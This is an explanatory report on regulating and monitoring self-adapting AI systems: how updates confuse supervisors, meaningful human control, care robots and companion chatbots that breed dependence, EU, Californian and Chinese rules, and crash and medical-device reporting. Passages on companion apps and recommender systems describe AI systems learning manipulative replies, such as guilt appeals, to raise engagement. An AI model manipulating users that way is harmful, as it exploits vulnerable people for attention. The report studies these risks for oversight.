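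Trying out a new version of a system may not give people an accurate idea of it. In the dissertation *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), Kim found that people who had tried a new collision-warning system were more confident that they understood it, but did not understand it better. Trying a system that helped to control the car did improve their understanding, though not necessarily their confidence. Features that stayed the same helped people understand the new system, and inconsistent features made it harder to understand.

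All these changes came from makers or experimenters. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) comes closer to learning in use, because its software agent changed in response to the user's own feedback. People tended to assume that a change was an improvement. They were better at detecting harmful changes when they saw examples in which the old and new versions behaved differently. Showing such examples could also reduce the update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe, at least for supervisors who have time to look at them.

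### Updates that preserve familiar behaviour

Developers can try to avoid new errors instead of explaining them. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 930, but both are right in only 855, the score is 855/900, or 95%. Although the new version is more accurate, it makes 45 errors in cases where the supervisor had good reason to trust the old one. Akhtyamov's test for changes to the alert-screening system required a compatibility score of at least 99.5%.

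Ordinary retraining can produce far lower compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 cases and then trained new versions on 5,000. Every new version performed better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 76% down to 40%. The lowest score was for a model that predicted deaths in hospital, where the new version got 60% of the cases wrong that the old version had got right.

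Their remedy is to add a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version preserve more of the old one's correct answers. In tests, developers could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but further improvements reduced accuracy more. A strict compatibility requirement can therefore block a useful update, as can a strict minimum for every group of patients.

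The same problem occurs in language models. In *MUSCLE* (2024), some updates made more than 60% of results worse on certain tasks, and updates with smaller overall gains caused more of these new errors. A small added component reduced the errors and kept most of the gains. If this pattern also holds for systems that retrain themselves, frequent small changes could be particularly bad for supervisors, who would have to learn new weaknesses for little improvement.

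Developers cannot easily predict where an update will cause new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of language models and found that no single warning sign worked for all of them. In one such error, an older model asked to name the loudest animal gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The old model's lack of confidence did not fully explain these errors, so developers' tests have to include cases that the old version handled easily.

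### A safeguard or somebody to blame?

Supervision can be a safeguard, as shown by the drivers who braked before their cars handed over control. But it can also let a company blame a person who had no realistic chance of preventing an accident. The operator of the 20 parcel robots has a stop button, but may be helping another robot when somebody gets hurt. If the courier firm's procedures require the operator to monitor "all robots at all times", the firm can blame the operator for breaking an impossible rule.

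Mao and colleagues argue that accountability requires at least one person with both decisive control and an informed understanding of what the system does. In this example, neither the operator nor the developer's engineers meet that condition at the moment of the accident. The operator has some control but too little information, while the engineers understand the robot but are not watching it. The firm and the developer should answer for this arrangement because they chose it.

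"Meaningful human control" is a name for supervision that gives a person real control over a system. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace the term to the debate about autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 began to promote it in 2013. Supporters argued that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's instruction, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. A doctor who approves 200 dose changes an hour is in much the same position, with little time to understand each one.

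Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, sets out nine principles for putting meaningful human control into practice. One of them, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the design or operation to know what the system can and cannot do, be able to act, and understand their own moral responsibility. Another, tracking, requires the system to respond to human reasons and intentions. Calvert also recommends built-in safeguards in case control fails. Calvert counts designers and regulators among the people who exercise control, which makes it harder to put all the responsibility on the person nearest the machine.

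Calvert's principle on updating is the most relevant to self-adaptive systems. According to this principle, supervisors can improve control through training and experience, and machines can improve it by updating themselves. The experiments on updates suggest a further condition, that the machine must not change faster than its supervisor can learn. A developer could meet this condition by limiting how often the system changes, or by letting the supervisor practise with each new version before it goes into use.

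The principles come from a review of existing ideas, and measuring whether a real system meets them is still difficult. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines surveys with simulator driving data, but presents its results only as preliminary evidence for the method.

More human control is not always safer. Abbink and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot be drunk, and that machines can be faster and more accurate than people. If supervisors often reject correct advice or brake for no reason, an authority might reduce the risk by giving them fewer decisions to make.

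Developers can test whether supervision works by introducing harmless faults during ordinary shifts and counting how many the operators correct in time. If a robot would cause ten dangerous situations a year without supervision, and operators correct six out of ten test faults, the safety case should assume that about four dangerous situations a year will remain. The developer would have to repeat the test after any large change in the robot's behaviour, because the operators learned to supervise the earlier version.

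## What if the system adapts to the person it serves?

A system that adapts to a person learns from that person's reactions, but its own behaviour also changes those reactions. It can therefore get higher ratings while the person becomes weaker, lonelier or more dependent. Existing rules deal well with the force of a robot's blow but poorly with gradual change in the person. Very few experiments on this problem have tested a system that learned while in use. In most, researchers chose the system's settings or gave it a memory.

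### A robot that helps too much

Suppose a care robot helps an 80-year-old man to stand up from his chair. He rates each lift from 1 to 10, and the managing system uses the ratings to adjust how much of the lifting the robot does. More help is more comfortable, so it earns higher ratings and the robot provides more of it. Meanwhile his legs do less work and lose strength, which makes the help more valuable to him. With invented figures:

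| Month | Share of lifting done by the robot | Average rating | Lifts per day | Attempts in ten when he can stand up alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 40% | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 70% | 9 | 14 | 2 |

Satisfaction and use both rise, and most companies would call that a success. The ratings are accurate, because on any given day he does prefer more help. But the managing system compares today's ratings for two settings, and the comparison that matters is how strong he would be after eight months of each. No amount of daily feedback can provide that comparison.

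A maker's updates can create the same loop. Recommender systems, for example, choose what people see online. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that repeatedly retraining and tuning them to improve short-term measures can favour strategies that manipulate users in the long run.

A loop can also hide its own errors, as with the intensive-care alarm that learned from its own log. The rescue robot of Lestingi and colleagues uses cues such as demographic details to predict whether a bystander will help, and it is designed to retrain this predictor when accuracy falls. If the predictor wrongly predicts that older people will refuse, the robot may stop asking them and so collect no evidence that they would have agreed.

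### Factory robots and cars

*A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) covers 80 works on factory robots that adjust to individual workers. Many of the robots adapted to a worker's speed, experience or fatigue. In one experiment, a robot matched its pace to the worker's and used heart signals to measure stress. Stress fell and production stayed high, although such signals do not fully capture how stressed a person feels. In a polishing experiment, a high level of automation helped workers recover from fatigue but left them less aware of their surroundings.

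These benefits depend on what the robot does when the worker is calm. Suppose it speeds up by 1% after every shift in which the worker shows no stress. After 30 such shifts it runs about 35% faster (1.01^30 ≈ 1.35). The worker gets more work for coping well, and would have a reason to look stressed if they understood the rule.

The evidence on whether a robot's speed causes strain is mixed. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025) cites work in which faster movement made workers more agitated, and other work in which it increased their trust. The factory experiment in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found no significant effect of speed pattern or distance on mental workload, which was low throughout. The paper attributes this to the interaction remaining predictable, which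 may not hold for a robot that keeps adjusting itself.

*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration robot arm that sorts objects on a conveyor belt and, while in use, learns the categories from its operator's gestures. Poor training could make the arm move unexpectedly and injure the operator. In the paper's simulations of a similar arm, raising the belt's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second led to a breach of the safety distance.

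Driver assistance could drift in the same way if it adjusts to the driver's habits. A car might copy the gap its driver leaves when driving manually, while the driver's idea of a normal gap comes increasingly from the car. If the gap starts at 2 seconds and shrinks by 5% a month, it will be 1.08 seconds after a year. At 100 km/h, that is 30 metres instead of 56. The driver may still be satisfied, so a vehicle authority would do better to set a minimum gap than to ask about satisfaction.

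### Contact force, predictability and mental strain

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets precise limits on contact force for each part of the body. A robot may clamp a hand with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and may strike a hand that is free to move with up to twice that force. The clamping limit for the face is 65 newtons, and contact with the eyes or larynx is never acceptable. The insurers took the accompanying pressure limits from an experiment that measured the pressure at which 100 people began to feel pain.

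ISO, the international standards body, put these limits into a technical specification on collaborative robots. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, absorbed that specification. Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, points out that the limits are now in an "informative" annex, so they are guidance, not requirements. They may also change, since experts began drafting a new standard on contact thresholds in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

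An adaptive robot can pass a force test and later exceed the limit. Suppose a free impact on the hand measures 220 newtons at 1 metre per second. If the contact behaves like a spring, the peak force is proportional to speed, so a robot that has learned to move at 1.3 metres per second will strike with 286 newtons, just over the limit of 280. DGUV asks for new measurements after a program change, but a change that the robot makes itself may go unnoticed. A better safeguard is DGUV's rule that whoever measures the force must ignore any speed limit that is not a safety function, and so must test at the highest speed the robot could reach. That test already covers any speed the robot might learn.

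The part of ISO 10218 that deals with complete installations does not cover the man in the chair, because it excludes healthcare, consumer products and service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025). A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. Adigun and colleagues found in 2021 that the industrial robot standards did not specifically describe how to handle machine learning.

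The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further on mental strain by requiring manufacturers to reduce the operator's psychological stress to the minimum possible. They must avoid a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. People do not choose their heart rate, which weakens any argument that the worker sets the pace of the robot that speeds up in response to it. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must also tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they understand. It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe.

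These provisions set no threshold for stress, so an inspector has no figure like the 140 newtons to test against. They require the machine to explain its next action, but not to point out that it would have acted differently last week. They also focus on the operator and on hazardous situations. A slow loss of leg strength in a person who enjoys the help doesn't fit well into either category, and the provisions don't require the manufacturer to look for it.

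### Chatbots that remember

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to for friendship or emotional support. Many general-purpose chatbots are now used this way too. Such a chatbot can adapt to a person without any change to its model, because software summarises earlier conversations and gives the model the summary before the next conversation.

Memory by itself seems to have modest effects. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's used a questionnaire, and a third's knew nothing about them. People grew closer to the chatbot in all three groups, and memory made no significant difference (d, the difference in standard deviations, was 0.03). Memory also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions. They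 did accept somewhat more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17), and the rate at which they revealed personal information grew faster, but these results were exploratory. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which develops such models, and five days is a short time for dependence to develop.

The chatbot's manner matters more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal calculations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions initially scored 11 points higher than the distant ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth session. Yet people were on average 6 points sadder when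 conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more person showed this pattern. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, close to how models released in 2025 typically behave. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health. This is a milder form of the care robot's loop, in which demand grows without any increase in benefit.

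Flattery from a chatbot can also make people less satisfied with their real social contact. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People whose chatbot actively affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral chatbot (d = 0.20), though they spent no less time with other people. The chatbots had no memory between conversations, so limits on memory would not have prevented the effect.

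Findings on loneliness point both ways:

- In a two-week trial with 296 new students, chatting with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence diary, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Texting a randomly chosen fellow student did help, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%.
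- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, over a semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, but significantly faster among those with the app.
- The meta-analysis *Digital bridges to social connection* found a large reduction from robot pets (an effect of −1.17) and almost none from conversational robots (−0.08), with only two studies of each. A robot seal that cannot hold a conversation may be better company than one that can.
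- In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a meta-analysis of studies with older people, none of the ten studies that measured loneliness found that it got worse. But the analysis compares people before and after, so some might have improved anyway.

Heavy use looks worse, though the evidence is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked more, and the study had no group without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which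 word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

None of these trials tested what happens when a company keeps tuning a chatbot to hold people's attention. The same paper cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. These replies increased engagement. Training a system to increase time spent would reward such replies, so the system could learn to use them without anyone designing it to.

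### Four legal responses

| Place | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Bans AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerability, if significant harm is likely | In force since February 2025 |
| California | Requires notices, a suicide protocol and extra protection for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| China | Restricts human-like services that foster dependence | Draft published in December 2025; final rules appear to have applied since July 2026 |
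| United States (federal) | Inquiry into companion chatbots under consumer protection powers | Information orders sent in September 2025; these set no rules for products |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour, impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It separately prohibits exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans cover distortion the developer did not intend, so they can be applied to a system that found a harmful tactic by itself. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

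Gradual change is much harder to bring under these bans. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) criticised the draft law for protecting behaviour but not preferences, and proposed a ban on purposefully distorting what people want. Lawmakers kept the law focused on behaviour. The man in the chair makes an informed choice every time he accepts help, and the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found attachment without measurable harm to health. An authority would struggle to prove significant harm from such evidence.

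California's law, SB 243, applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill came closer to addressing the feedback loop by restricting unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

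The Chinese draft addressed the loop more directly. It banned services designed to replace social contact or induce addiction. It also required providers to assess users' dependence, issue a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and get separate consent before training models on people's conversations.

These two-hour reminders would come too late for most of the effects the trials found. The heaviest user in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and Kirk and colleagues produced attachment with conversations of five to ten minutes. The reminders may still help the small number of people who talk to a chatbot all night.

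The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test AI companions for harm to children and how they earn money from engagement. Their answers could give the agency internal measurements that outside researchers never see.

### Limit it, disclose it or let people choose?

Many users want personalisation, which is a good argument for leaving the choice to them. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, 40.7% of those whose chatbot remembered data from their wearable sensors praised its memory or use of data, compared with 14.3% of the others. Some people without the feature asked for it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning what each individual wants, but concedes that a system might gradually shift what people want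 towards whatever is commercially useful.

Choice is a weak safeguard when people choose after a short trial. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% picked the flattering one, mostly because it made them feel understood. Disclosure is also a weak safeguard. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues easily recognised when a chatbot had a memory, but they also thought the relationship-seeking versions without one were personalised. A notice that "this chatbot remembers you" would be accurate but would not warn users about the relationship-seeking behaviour that caused the attachment.

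*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes making choice more meaningful by having systems learn how users want their preferences to change. It rejects a ban on all influence, since people often agree to having their preferences changed. The man could say at the start that he wants to be able to stand up alone in six months. The robot would then put this goal above his daily ratings, much as a physiotherapist would.

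It makes most sense to limit what the system tries to maximise. A general limit on memory would remove something people value, with little evidence that it protects them. Users would lose much less from a ban on using time spent or satisfaction as the only goal of adaptation. For children, and for people who depend on a care robot and cannot easily stop using it, an authority could reasonably go further and require a professional to set how far the system can adapt.

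To check the result, the authority has to measure something that the system does not influence through its own ratings, such as whether the man can stand up alone or how often a chatbot's user sees friends. It also needs a comparison group, chosen at random, whose system does not adapt. Detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction (d = 0.20) with a four-in-five chance takes about

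2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.20² ≈ 390 people per group

A chatbot company with millions of users could run this test every year. A care robot maker with 200 customers would have too few people for it, but a loss of strength as large as the one in the table would show up in a much smaller group.

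## How do authorities find out what a system does in use?

Authorities learn what a system does in use mainly from its developer, who must report serious accidents. These reports capture car crashes fairly well but wrong diagnoses poorly, and they rarely show whether a system has changed. Nearly all the evidence comes from products that their makers update, so judgments about how well the same channels would work for products that change themselves are mostly inference.

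| Channel | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's reports | Accidents above a legal threshold | Near misses, errors nobody notices, facts the developer leaves out |
| Logs | What the system measured and did | Whatever its sensors failed to detect |
| Inspections and audits | The product or its files on one day | Changes made afterwards |
| Complaints | Behaviour that alarms people nearby | Harm that people cannot see or trace to the system |
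| Independent tests | Behaviour in chosen situations | Other situations, and what other copies have learned |
| Continuous data feeds | Trends across a fleet | Anything the feed does not measure |

An authority that buys a new parcel robot and tests it will measure a speed limit of 4 km/h, even if the robots on the street have since learned a limit of 6.4 km/h. To measure the learned limit, it would have to test robots already in use on the street.

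Logs have a different weakness, in that they can miss what the system fails to detect. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain that some conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour will inevitably remain unknown when a complex system goes into use. If the system's model leaves something out, only measures outside the system can reveal it. For example, a robot that cannot detect a white cane may log an empty pavement when a blind pedestrian is there, and the authority will hear about the problem only if the pedestrian complains.

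### Crash reporting in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and to crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

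A company has five days to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles that can do all the driving themselves, at least in some conditions, the same deadline applies if any vehicle had to be towed away. Less serious crashes of these vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage are also included if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something.

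The deadline starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order requires less reporting on partial automation, which a driver must watch constantly. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the agency for no longer requiring a report when such a car only needs towing after a crash. A car can be badly damaged without its airbags going off, so this leaves a gap in the data on the kind of automation most drivers can buy.

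Oversight also depends on honest reporting. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a driverless Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later settled with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully.

### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a driverless car that blocks an ambulance does not have to appear in the reports, even if the patient dies. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances.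 The agency gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions.

Complaints can fill part of this gap. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a September 2026 petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied three links to videos. The agency's file lists no crashes or manufacturer reports, but the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. Videos are good evidence that something happened, but they give little indication of how often, which the agency could learn from the cars' speed data.

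An audit can start before anything has gone wrong. On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into the data behind the company's claim that the car meets federal safety standards. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as not applying to the car. Such an audit checks the basis for the original certification, so it would not show how the car drives after a later update.

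The US government is also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These rules would give regulators a reason to collect data on blocked ambulances and speeding as well as collisions.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to two separate agreements. The United States belongs only to the agreement that covers Regulation No. 26, so it would have to write the rules into its own law before they bind anyone there.

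Global rules for driverless vehicles require developers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after release (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data that an authority can examine. The developer must also have an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and must show that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human.

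According to the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits a product that changes, because a test result applies to one version while monitoring can continue through every update. But it also makes the authority depend more on data the developer collects. Important details were still unsettled shortly before adoption. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a May 2026 working document lists system updates, their thresholds and the practical side of monitoring as subjects for further work.

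The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, but not parcel robots. GlobalAutoRegs reports that expert groups think delivery robots may need a vehicle category in future. The US reporting order probably excludes parcel robots too, because it defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for public roads. A parcel robot that knocks someone over may therefore be subject to weaker reporting rules than a robotaxi that has a minor collision.

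### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the largest analysis of driverless cars. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common than for human drivers.

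The comparison group is everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo left out motorways and weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it could not adjust for time of day. The company argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on road safety today. That is fair, but an authority might reasonably expect a machine to do better than an average that includes drunk drivers.

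Waymo raised the crash rate for human drivers because they do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage 74%. The adjustment is sensible, but it uses a national estimate, and the true figure may differ from city to city.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals and data anyone can download. The best independent check is the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. They read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

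The federal database held 1,692 records, many of them duplicates. The researchers reduced these to 977 incidents and then to 736 relevant crashes, of which they judged only 22% worth reporting to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The study counted 14 injury crashes and seven more in which nobody knew whether anyone was hurt. If all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's rate would still have been about 72% lower. The rate was lower partly because nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

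The independent researchers relied on Waymo's own reports and mileage for much of their data. Even if the cars had driven 10% fewer miles than Waymo stated, their crash rate would still have been about 65% lower than the human rate. The evidence that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than average drivers is therefore strong. It doesn't extend to other companies, and Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

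### How many miles it takes to notice a change

The 82% figure also combines every version of Waymo's software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data for each, so a bad update can go unnoticed in the average. If the latest version had doubled the rate of injury crashes over the last five million miles, it would have added about three crashes to a total of about 180, and the published figure would still be 82%.

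How far must a fleet drive before an authority could notice? Suppose harmful events happen once per million miles and a change doubles the rate. The authority wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Over nine million miles, it should expect 9 events at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If it raises the alarm at 15 events, the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, gives

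P(15 or more events, if 9 are expected) ≈ 4%

P(15 or more events, if 18 are expected) ≈ 79%

Nine million miles is therefore almost enough, and about 9.1 million gives 80%. This assumes that the authority knows the old rate exactly, looks only for an increase and checks once, at the end. If it has to estimate the old rate from driving before the change, it needs roughly 18 million miles from before the change and the same distance after it. Detecting a rise of 20% instead of 100% would take about 165 million miles, even if the authority knew the old rate.

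Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a doubling of that rate would show up after about 13.5 million miles. They drive millions of miles a week, so they could cover that distance in weeks. But Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take more than 800 million miles.

A rise in the injury rate takes much longer to detect in a small fleet. With 200 cars that have the same injury rate and each drive 40,000 miles a year, it would take about 20 months to detect a doubling of that rate. If their maker sends out an update every two months, no version will ever drive far enough. The problem is extreme for a system that changes itself every night, because the authority can never collect much evidence about one version.

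Authorities could detect changes in safety sooner by counting events that happen more often than injuries. If a car brakes hard for a pedestrian 100 times per million miles, a doubling of that rate would show after about 90,000 miles. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop of 30 safety specialists at which near misses were a major topic. Participants agreed that early-warning measures are critical, and they called for continuous checks because over-the-air updates can make a system less stable or less secure.

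Counting frequent events, such as braking for pedestrians, can also mislead. A car that stops detecting pedestrians will brake for them less often, so the count looks better as the danger grows. An authority that uses such a safety performance indicator should ask for evidence that the indicator rises and falls with actual harm. It could also measure near misses with roadside cameras, which don't rely on the car's own sensing.

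### Medical errors that nobody reports

A wrong diagnosis is much harder to notice than a crash. If software misses a tumour, the patient may go home reassured, and people may not connect the disease with the software when it appears a year later.

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The reports go into a public FDA database called MAUDE.

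Three studies suggest that this database captures failures of AI poorly. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. In 82% of them, the problem was the data fed into the device, such as an unusable image. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for only 7% of reports but were about four times as likely to involve harm. Data problems may dominate the reports partly because staff notice a spoiled image at once but have difficulty recognising a wrong answer that seems plausible.

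Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 25% of the reports, and that another 35% had too little information to tell. If a report lacks the information to tell whether AI was involved, it is unlikely to show which version was running. Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined reports on about 950 devices for *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) and concluded that the reporting system is not adequate for assessing the devices' safety.

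MAUDE also does not record how many scans a device has read, so ten reports could mean ten errors in a thousand scans or in ten million. As far as anyone knows, the devices in these studies were locked or updated by their makers, and a device that learned in use would be even harder to monitor.

Hospitals could look for errors instead of waiting for reports. Suppose software wrongly clears 1 scan in 100, and radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans it has cleared. By the calculation above, they would need to re-read about 900 scans to notice that the error rate had doubled. At 200 scans a month, this would take four and a half months, which is slow but probably much faster than relying on complaints. Re-reading catches only errors that a second reader can see. When a diagnosis is confirmed only months later, as in the Fibresolve study, the hospital has to link the software's answer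 to that final diagnosis.

### What EU incident reporting will add

The AI Act's reporting duty will cover an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, harm to health counts as "serious" if it is life-threatening, puts somebody in hospital or impairs the body, even temporarily. An indirect link between the system and the harm is enough, for example when a doctor relies on the system's wrong analysis and the patient suffers. The developer of a supervised system therefore cannot avoid reporting merely by pointing out that a person made the final decision.

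For products that work close to people, the duty will add less than it seems to. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law, and for medical devices it adds only reports about fundamental rights. The clearest gains will be for stand-alone systems and machinery.

The AI Act's definition also leaves out near misses, whereas EU medical device law covers incidents that might have led to serious harm. If a parcel robot swerves into a cyclist's path and the cyclist avoids it, the Act would not require a report, though the authority would learn as much from that event as from a collision. Gradual harm is another difficulty. The man whose care robot weakens his legs over eight months may well suffer serious harm, but nobody would say that an incident had happened on any particular day.

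### When copies of one product drift apart

A fleet average describes individual copies well only if they all behave in much the same way. If ten out of 1,000 parcel robots learn a habit that makes them ten times as dangerous as the rest, the fleet's average risk rises by only 9%, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation. People on the streets where those ten robots work still face ten times the risk.

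The developer therefore has to compare the robots with each other as well as with their past behaviour. Checking all 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 50 false alarms even if every robot were fine, so the first comparison should only select robots for a closer look. Each selected robot could then run the same test course, with the same obstacles and a dummy pedestrian, and the developer could compare its results with those from the first assessment. An authority could repeat the test on robots it picks at random, because a developer may pick ones that perform well.

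Copies that learn from each other or receive the same settings will change in similar ways. That makes them easier to monitor, since all their miles count as evidence about one system, but a bad change then affects every copy at once.

### Which version was running?

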